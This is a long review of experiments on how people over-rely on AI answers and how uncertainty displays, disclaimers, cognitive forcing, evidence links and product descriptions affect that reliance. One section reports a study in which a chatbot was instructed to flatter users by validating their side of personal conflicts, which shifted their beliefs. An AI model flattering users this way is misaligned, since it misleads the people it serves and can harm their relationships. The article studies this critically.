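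Better instructions can help models show their uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues wrote prompts that encouraged models to reflect on their confidence before expressing it, which improved the match between wording and confidence by up to 61%. People preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons. But the researchers measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer, so a model that always made the same mistake would still score well for sounding sure.

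### Two conditions for a useful display

An uncertainty display can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the signal is informative and users read it correctly. In the earlier invented example, the user caught 16 of the 20 errors by checking the 30 answers in which the model had low confidence. If the display were random, she would catch only about six by checking 30 answers. She would also catch only about six with an informative display if she mistook the expressed uncertainty for politeness and chose which 30 answers to check at random.

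Most of the experiments in this section tested only one of these conditions. Kim, Liao and colleagues, like Warren and colleagues, assigned signs of confidence without regard to accuracy, so both studies measured reactions to a signal that carried no information. Tao and colleagues and Liu and Cohan measured signals but not how users responded to them. Villavicencio and colleagues showed people real signals that hadn't been corrected for overconfidence. The disappointing results therefore don't prove that a better display would fail. In the game by Zhou and colleagues, players who saw perfectly reliable wording nearly always chose well, though no real model provides such a signal.

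Which signals are informative also depends on the task. Warren and colleagues cite research in which programmers worked faster when a tool highlighted the code they were likely to edit, whereas highlighting in the trial by Bo and colleagues reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

Designers can test the two conditions separately. They can measure the signal's AUC and calibration on questions that users ask. They can also show people a score of 85% and ask how many of 100 answers with that score they would expect to be right. If people say 85 but only 60 are right, designers need to correct the score, because explaining it more clearly would only make the overestimate more convincing.

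## Experiments on warnings and on interfaces that slow users down

The easiest remedy for overestimation is a standing notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Because the notice is the same for every answer, a company can show it without measuring the model's uncertainty. But users can't learn from it which answers are wrong, so at best it makes them check more.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The researchers wrote three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses, and each student chose one diagnosis per case. Students then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other diagnosis, and they could switch. They switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

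The notice could still be useful. Few students followed the advice in either group, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. A fairer test would need people who start out trusting the tool. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. And because the cases were ambiguous, a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

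### A disclaimer, marked words and an unstated answer

Participants in the trial by Bo and colleagues were more trusting. The 400 participants each answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, in one of four forms:

- plain advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation
- the same advice with a disclaimer, which began "Remember to verify this information"
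- the same advice with doubtful words marked in red or pink, based on token probabilities
- an implicit answer, which argued for an option without stating it, or left out the last step of the jar calculation

The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that the rates at which people follow right advice and wrong advice would each stay the same if the AI were more accurate.

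| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Appropriate decisions if 50% of the advice is right | Appropriate decisions if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Marked words | 52% | 38% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

All three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often. But with marked words and implicit answers, people also followed right advice less often, so much of the change was a general reluctance to follow the AI, although the drops for right advice could be due to chance. Marked words would improve decisions only if less than about 56% of the advice were right, and implicit answers only if less than about 70% were.

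The disclaimer was the only design that reliably improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The same disclaimer appeared after right and wrong advice, so it gave people no information about which was which. It may have prompted them to reread the argument, which is enough to expose some errors in a logic problem. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction (a deliberate step or delay that makes users think) to interrupt the habit of accepting advice.

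However, the evidence for the disclaimer is modest. The p-value was 0.04 on a task with only two questions, and the researchers made nine comparisons with plain advice on that task alone. The groups' final scores also didn't differ measurably. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They could have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice.

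With the jars, no design improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. When the AI left out the last step of the calculation, the share of people who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% for good advice and from 85% to 57% for bad advice. Many people probably decided that their own guess was good enough. Marked words reduced the share who adopted good advice in full from 47% to 30%. The disclaimer reduced full adoption of bad advice from 32% to 21%, but it may also have reduced adoption of good advice. People can't verify a bean count from a photograph, so a reminder to verify was less useful here than on the logic questions.

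People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision (following wrong advice or rejecting right advice) than after a right one, though the marked-words group was the only individual group in which this difference was statistically reliable. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice.

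The disclaimer also added little time, while people who had to work out an implicit answer spent much longer on the advice. Participants rated plain advice highest. Those who saw marked words rated the advice less accurate and less helpful, though the advice was the same.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

A warning label can change what people think of a chatbot without much reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

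One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI. The second stated that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The plain AI label, the kind that recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table gives the effects of the other two labels in standard deviations, compared with no label.

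| What the researchers measured | Flattery label | Flattery and harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Users' belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically reliable. But the effects on trust were small too, and the estimates for users' belief that they were in the right are only a little smaller. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that a label had no meaningful effect on influence only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the harm label's effect on willingness to repair the conflict meets that standard.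 So the labels didn't greatly reduce the chatbot's influence, but they could have reduced it about as much as they reduced trust.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why the chatbot might still influence people despite the labels. The labels didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may matter more than a considered opinion of the chatbot. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

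The researchers leave open how far this applies to warnings about factual errors. Those warnings are easier to act on than warnings about flattery, because users can look up a date but can't look up who was to blame for an argument.

### How often assistants warn, and whether users still notice

Companies can also put warnings in the answers themselves, but by 2025 these had become rare in medical answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked a range of models 500 common patient questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

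Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. They queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so the study did not cover notices on a chatbot's screen. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication safety.

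For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their detailed results, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally would give about 10%. That is still a fall, but its size depends largely on which company's model a patient uses.

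Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. But a warning on every answer becomes less useful as the tool improves. A user who checks every answer will find an error in one of every five if the tool is right 80% of the time, but in only one of every 50 if it is right 98% of the time. Suppose the second tool instead shows a warning on only 10% of its answers, and those answers contain 60% of its errors. If she checks only the answers with warnings, she will find an error in about one of every eight.

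People who often see the same warning may stop noticing it (habituation), or may still notice it but have learned that it is usually unfounded. Either would weaken a permanent notice over time. Bo and colleagues raise this risk and expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying disclaimers or showing them only when errors are especially likely. They didn't measure the risk, however, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times. The medical students may have seen ChatGPT's notice many times before the experiment, which could be another reason it had no effect.

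A warning might even increase trust if users take it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) proposes this after a survey of 52 people, one of whom wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The idea is worth testing, but the survey provides very little evidence for it. It found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared, and its main measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

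In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. Only a few studies have tested this approach, and a company would have to update the descriptions as its models changed.

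### Making users think first

Designers can make it harder for users to accept an answer without thinking, instead of asking them to be careful. Researchers call features that do this "cognitive forcing functions." The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

The standard experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the most carbohydrate-heavy ingredient with a similar-tasting one that had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. Others had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

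The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures for right advice are approximate because they are calculated from the other two columns. People without AI answered the same questions but saw no advice.

| What participants had | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong | Meals where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
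| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Across all meals, forcing made no measurable difference, because people apparently lost some of the benefit of right advice. If these rates held for a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

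The three forcing designs didn't differ measurably, even though having to click a button takes less effort than having to answer first. Everyone in the trial by Bo and colleagues answered first, so even the group with plain advice was using a mild form of cognitive forcing, and the other designs had to improve on that group's results to show a benefit.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task more difficult. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

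The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers worried that such designs could widen the gap between people who already think hard about advice and people who don't. The compulsory verification button in the Penn State experiment at least made everyone take the first step toward checking, though people could click it without thinking.

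Most of these experiments involve a single choice with a single piece of advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on chatbots that manipulate users, notes that cognitive forcing reduces blind acceptance more reliably than explanations do in such tasks. It adds that no known study had tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations.

Longer tasks give designers more points at which to ask users a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied AI writing tools that show a plan of the steps they will take. Some of the 214 participants had to answer short questions about the AI's plan before they could review its draft. One group answered questions about which assumptions the plan made, another about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third answered both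 sets.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions was no improvement and may have been worse, so more friction isn't necessarily better. Users, however, found the what-if questions more helpful. It makes sense that the assumption questions worked better for a written plan, because a wrong assumption is already in the text, while a what-if question can lead the user away from it.

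### Making evidence easier to check

An interface can also make answers easier to check, rather than adding effort before users accept them. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages.

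| Measure | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but people kept about as much of the AI's text as before. With ordinary links, people who trusted the AI more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. Participants said they left the text alone because they had only about 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and the interface was cluttered on a small screen. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." In terms of the earlier inequality, PaperTrail made people think errors were more likely but may not have made checking any easier.

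The study can't show that people relied on the AI too much. The measure counts changed words, and someone who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to change it. One participant questioned the AI to verify its answers and made no edits. The sample was also small. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for barely engaging with the tasks or because delays had kept them from using the information, and the remaining 26 may have been too few to detect a moderate effect on editing.

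Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers knew which ones, so they could measure errors directly. To check the answers, participants had either the full article, three passages found by a keyword search, or an explanation written by an AI.

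The acceptance rates and the last column below are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Correct judgements if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 89% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 84% |
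| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 92% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. With AI explanations, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The retrieved passages saved time without leading people to accept so many wrong answers, though people rejected more right ones. If a tool were right 90% of the time, AI explanations would give the highest overall accuracy, but people would accept about six wrong answers per 100 answers, compared with two or three with the other kinds of help.

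Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was right or wrong. But they had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given, so the explanations were not an independent check, although they sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. Explanations from a model asked to look for errors might do better. Participants didn't trust the explanations more than the articles or passages, but when given explanations, they put more trust in the AI that had supposedly produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

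For short answers, such as a location, the kind of help did not measurably affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with AI explanations, and possibly than those with passages. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary depends on.

People seem willing to read evidence when it is easy to open. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents they could open on the same screen. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less often when the AI also explained its verdict, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

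In early trials, some people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore limited participants to five minutes per claim and asked them to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, not whether the claim was true. Few chatbot users spend five minutes on each claim or have checking claims as their task.

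## Product names, documentation and advertising claims

Users form an opinion of an AI tool before they use it, perhaps from a product page, a benchmark score, a colleague's recommendation or just the word "AI" in its name. Their expectations can be high even when nobody has made a specific claim. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) found that people expected a tool for spotting meeting requests in emails to be right about 75% of the time.

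Describing a tool as AI-assisted can raise users' expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Before two of the three rounds, the researchers falsely told them that AI would assist the mouse. The students rated their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7 for those rounds and 3.6 for the other round, but their speed and accuracy didn't measurably differ.

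### Belief in an AI that does nothing

Researchers can use a sham AI to test the effect of expectations, much as medical researchers use a placebo. People do the same task with and without a supposed AI that has no effect on the task, so any difference in their beliefs or results must come from chance or from what the researchers told them.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told people that an AI would watch them through their webcam, estimate their stress and choose word puzzles of a suitable difficulty, but the puzzles actually came in random order. In the second of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without. They expected to do better with it, and afterwards they still thought they had. Their ratings of their own performance fell in both conditions after they tried the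 puzzles, but the gap between the conditions didn't measurably shrink.

The first experiment, in which each person used only one version, gave weaker support. The webcam story made no reliable difference, but a simpler story that the AI would respond to people's mistakes raised their expectations and their later ratings. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people notice evidence that fits the story, such as an easy puzzle after a mistake, and overlook the rest.

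In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed the results of 64. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. The table compares people's estimates of their scores with their approximate actual scores, calculated from the reported percentages. People made the puzzle estimates before the task, and the letter estimates are averages from before and after.

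| Task | Estimate with sham AI | Estimate without AI | Actual with sham AI | Actual without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (out of 40) | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters (out of 200) | 142 | 130 | 180 | 179 |

People in both experiments overestimated the AI, crediting it with about three extra puzzles in one and 13 extra letters in the other, when the real difference was close to zero. But they didn't overestimate their own scores. In the puzzle experiment, their estimates with the sham AI were almost exactly right on average, because the help they imagined cancelled out their pessimism about themselves. A user can therefore estimate a result correctly while misjudging how much the tool contributed to it.

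In the letter task, people were also slightly faster with the sham AI (604 versus 611 milliseconds) and slightly more accurate. Kloft and colleagues see this as a real placebo effect on performance. The puzzle and mouse experiments found no such effect.

### Why a bad description may not lower expectations

In the letter experiment, half of the participants read that the AI was unreliable and risky, and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. The other half read a favourable description. On average, participants expected to do better with the AI, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups.

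The bad description may still have had an effect. The researchers estimated that it lowered ratings of performance with the AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but the data were consistent with anything from no effect to a one-point drop.

Some participants may not have taken in the description. Kloft and colleagues checked this in an online follow-up in which 90 people read the negative description. One group had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, while the other could continue whatever they answered. The second group expected to get about 20 more answers right with the AI than without it. The group that had to answer correctly expected only about three more, which was not reliably different from zero. They still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI, but by a smaller margin than the other group.

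Many participants wrote that an AI would help because helping is what AI is for, which suggests where their remaining optimism came from. This is a sensible inference, since companies rarely release a tool that makes its users perform worse. A warning that listed the tasks a tool fails at would be easier to believe, and Blanchard and colleagues found some evidence that such descriptions help people catch errors.

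### What happens to expectations after use

The puzzle experiment suggests that a flattering description still influences people after they have tried the tool, but other experiments found the reverse. A simple model makes them easier to compare:

belief after use = belief before use + k × (experience − belief before use)

Here k is how strongly people correct their belief in response to experience. If two groups start with different beliefs and have the same experience, it follows that

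gap after use = (1 − k) × gap before use

When k is 0, the description has as much influence after use as before, and when k is 1 it has none. Between 0 and 1, the gap narrows but people's judgements stay close to what they expected, which psychologists call assimilation. Above 1, the gap reverses in a contrast effect, so people who expected less end up with the higher opinion.

In the second puzzle experiment, k was close to 0. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reported a contrast effect instead. Participants planned a trip by chatting with what they thought was an AI, but a trained person was typing the replies. The researchers told some participants that the "bot" was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive.

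Before chatting with an AI assistant, people who had read descriptions that made it sound less competent rated its expected usability at 2.41 out of 5, while those who had read descriptions that made it sound more competent rated it at 3.10. People who had read no description expected almost as much as the second group (2.99). After the chat, the first group's usability rating rose by about 1.6 points to 4.02, and the second group's rose to 3.58. The first group was also more willing to keep using the assistant.

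Khadpe and colleagues think that people forgive mistakes more easily when they expect less. However, ratings rose in both groups, so people who expected a professional were not disappointed relative to their earlier ratings. They may have applied a stricter standard, since people expect better service from a travel agent than from a toddler. In that case, the groups may have held similar beliefs about what the assistant could do.

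Modest descriptions also make people less willing to try a product. When 80 other people read a description of the assistant without using it, their willingness to try it averaged 1.50 out of 5 if the description made it sound less competent and 2.95 if it made it sound more competent. A company that needs new customers therefore has a reason to oversell, even if some of them like the product less later.

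Kocielnik and colleagues tried to lower people's expectations of an email assistant by showing some of them a gauge with its true accuracy, which was only 50%. Those people still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% among those who saw no gauge, so the gauge removed only about 40% of the overestimate.

In a second experiment, people used the assistant on 20 emails. Some first saw the gauge, a set of examples or a slider that adjusted how readily the assistant flagged messages. This preparation raised acceptance from 4.6 to 5.2 out of 7 for a version that missed many meeting requests. It made no measurable difference for a version that mostly raised false alarms, which people liked better anyway. Lowering expectations may improve acceptance only when a tool would otherwise disappoint its users.

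In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six real language models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first read a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 when the page oversold it, 5.33 when the page was accurate and 4.79 when the page undersold it. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

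Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed with use but didn't close, which would put k between 0 and 1. Their main text tests how far people's ratings moved but not how large a gap remained. However, people with oversold models were using weaker models on average, which should have helped close the gap.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the page had no measurable effect on it. Changes in people's opinions were only weakly related to quality, and much more strongly related to whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. But the quality scores were noisy, which could hide a real link between quality and opinion. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better.

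In the acronym task, people with oversold models also submitted text about twice as similar to the model's wording as the text from people with undersold models. The page may have made them rely on the model more, but the weaker models may also have led them to work differently.

Descriptions of a tool can cover its motives as well as its abilities. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told different people that the same chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who thought it was caring also thought it performed better, though people who accept such a description may be more trusting to begin with. In MIT IMES's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, one of the researchers adds that a description changes how people talk to a chatbot, which then changes its replies.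 If so, groups given different descriptions of the same live chatbot also have different experiences with it, and the simple model above can't separate belief from experience.

These studies probably conflict partly because they measured different things. Von Felten and colleagues found no reliable effect on ratings of workload or usability after use, but in interviews many students still described the mouse as smoother or faster with AI. Kosch and colleagues also found no effect on workload. People may keep believing that a tool helps when they can't easily see what they would have achieved without it, and stop believing it sooner when failures are obvious. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

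### The Microsoft Copilot decision

The National Advertising Division (2025), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, examined real product texts in its decision on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It opened the case itself as part of routine monitoring and closed it on 30 May.

Microsoft used the name "Copilot" for assistants in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and for a chatbot called Business Chat. Copilot could create documents in Word and slides in PowerPoint, but Business Chat could only write text, which users had to copy and paste into those programs. Yet Microsoft advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" and Business Chat as helping "in the flow of work".

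The division concluded that readers would expect fewer manual steps and wouldn't necessarily understand how tools with the same name differed. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the limits of Business Chat. The theory that people generalise from one answer to the next would predict this confusion, because someone who has watched Copilot make slides has good reason to expect the same from anything else called Copilot.

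However, the decision doesn't show that customers were confused, and Microsoft's limited customer feedback gave no sign that they were. The division relied on its own reading of the advertisements, as it does when it has no reliable research on how consumers understand them. That is a reasonable way to decide what an advertisement implies, but it doesn't measure how many people believed the implied claim.

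After seeing demonstrations, the division upheld Microsoft's explicit claims that Copilot can summarise large amounts of data and draft new content. It also found that the advertising implied Copilot had no important limits on file size. Microsoft's support pages gave limits of 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting, but the claims didn't link to those pages. Even so, the division asked for no change. Few customers had complained, and in Microsoft's records from a typical working week, very few requests had failed or produced shortened results because a file was too large.

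This reasoning addresses the consequences of overestimating a tool rather than whether people overestimate it. A manager who thinks Copilot can rewrite a 50-page report overestimates it, but she loses nothing if she never tries. Records of failed requests also leave out people who discovered the limit earlier and stopped trying.

Microsoft argued that its buyers were mostly technical and business decision-makers who could ask questions during a sales process that took about nine months. The National Advertising Division replied that later explanations can't correct a misleading claim that attracts customers. It also treated Microsoft's support pages as advertising, because they were part of a website that sold Copilot licences.

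Microsoft also claimed that 67% of users "say they are more productive" by the sixth week, 70% by the tenth and 75% after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users. The division found that the survey measured whether people felt more productive, and that the word "say" didn't make this clear enough alongside such exact percentages and periods. It also noted that people who know Copilot is a productivity tool may answer accordingly, the same problem seen in placebo experiments. Developers in METR's trial likewise felt faster when they were slower. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

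Another reason the rise from 67% to 75% is weak evidence is that the survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time. Some of those who found it useless had probably stopped using it before the tenth week.

During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and that companies could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. The division didn't assess these claims, so their withdrawal doesn't show they were false. Microsoft welcomed the finding that it had evidence for Copilot's functions. It disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims, but said it would follow the recommendations.

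### How a true benchmark score can mislead

Accurate numbers in advertising can also lead users to overestimate a tool. The formulas of Vafa and colleagues imply that a benchmark score may not carry over to a user whose work has a different mix of tasks. Suppose a model completes 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. It scores 84% on a benchmark in which 80% of the tasks are short, but it would complete only 56.5% of a user's tasks if 70% of them were long.

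Everyday work also tends to involve several steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete a job with ten independent steps without error about 60% of the time. The standard for success may also differ between benchmarks and everyday work. Coding benchmarks often count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, code with hidden defects passed the on-screen checks.

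One tool can be more useful than another with the same accuracy, as Kocielnik and colleagues showed with two versions of an email assistant. Both versions were right on 10 of 20 emails, but the first missed two meeting requests and raised eight false alarms, while the second missed eight requests and raised two false alarms. People who used them estimated the first version's accuracy at 71% and the second's at 58%. Both estimates were above the actual 50%, but people had reason to prefer the first version, because ignoring a false alarm takes less effort than finding a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand.

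Scores can also make people underestimate a model. Researchers often build benchmarks from unusually hard tasks, because easy ones don't show which strong models are better. A reader who sees a score of 45% on such a test might conclude that the model will fail at about half of the ordinary emails she asks it to write. A score for an old model can cause the same mistake if the product now runs on a better one.

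People seem to respond to published scores. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they saw in practice, according to a summary by Morabito and colleagues. In their own experiment, Morabito and colleagues used product pages that resemble what a chatbot user might see today, with scores out of four for reasoning and creativity based on each model's position on a public leaderboard. But the pages also gave the model's name and release year, so the experiment can't show whether the scores themselves changed anyone's expectations. Rankings also don't show how far apart the models are, and the difference between first and second place may be too small to notice.

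Morabito and colleagues argue that leaderboards based on users' preferences partly measure what users expected. This is a serious concern when people can see the name of the product they are rating. It matters less if the leaderboard hides the models' names until people have voted, as long as voters can't recognise a model by its style.

### Whether users read the documentation

A page about a tool's limitations can correct expectations only if people read and understand it. Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model and what problems they found, but it is unclear how many ordinary users read them. The closest evidence is how much attention people paid to the short descriptions in these experiments. In the first puzzle experiment, Kosch and colleagues excluded 75 people, about a fifth of the total, because they couldn't correctly answer three questions about the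 instructions. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded 23% of participants from one experiment and 19% from the other for failing attention checks. In the second experiment, people looked at the gauge, examples or slider for an average of only 15 seconds.

These exclusions make sense for studying how a description affects people who have understood it. But because of them, the experiments probably overstate a description's effect on ordinary readers, who can skip it without losing any payment.

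None of these studies tested whether a real AI product's documentation leads users to overestimate it. The sham AI did nothing, Khadpe and colleagues used people in place of an AI, and Morabito and colleagues measured general impressions instead of asking how often the model would be right. The Copilot decision concerned real texts but included no data on what readers believed. An experiment could fill this gap by giving one group a product page, another a limitations page and a third neither. Each group would predict how many of 50 everyday tasks the model could complete, and the researchers would then run the tasks and compare the results with the predictions. They would have to repeat the experiment regularly, since even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are now more than a year old.

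## Experiments with programmers, and coding agents' reports of their own success

Descriptions of a tool should matter less once people can see what it does. Programmers can see this better than most users because they can run the code an AI writes. But a successful run shows only that the code works on the inputs someone tried. The code may still be insecure, fail on rare inputs or remove something the user wanted to keep.

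### Insecure code that looks secure to its author

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks in which security mattered. Everyone could search the web. 33 people could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 had no AI. The table shows how many solutions were secure. Its last row adds up several categories from the detailed results.

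| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI wrote secure code less often than people without it on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their own code as more secure on all five.

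One participant got encryption code that worked but did not return the tag a recipient needs to detect tampering. Because the code left the tag out, the participant assumed it wasn't needed. Another got signing code that failed to run, worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. This participant checked more than most chatbot users do, but tested only whether the code worked, not whether it was secure.

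The evidence is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. Perry and colleagues call the difference in security significant, but when they adjusted for people's training and experience, the overall effect of AI had a p-value of 0.056. No single task met the stricter significance threshold they used because they were testing five tasks. They also report that people who wrote secure code trusted the AI less. On the signing task, the average trust rating was 1.0 for people with secure solutions and 3.5 for the rest. But only 3% of the 33 people had a secure solution, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

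Other studies from the period found less harm. In *Lost at C*, an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students wrote part of a program in C, and Codex raised the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%. One of the researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, warned against drawing strong conclusions from a small study of students, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Using AI-assisted code may not be risky business* (2022). *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), which is about the same study, separates two claims that people often confuse, that an assistant suggests insecure code and that it causes programmers to ship more of it. The first can be true without the second, since programmers can reject or repair the suggestions.

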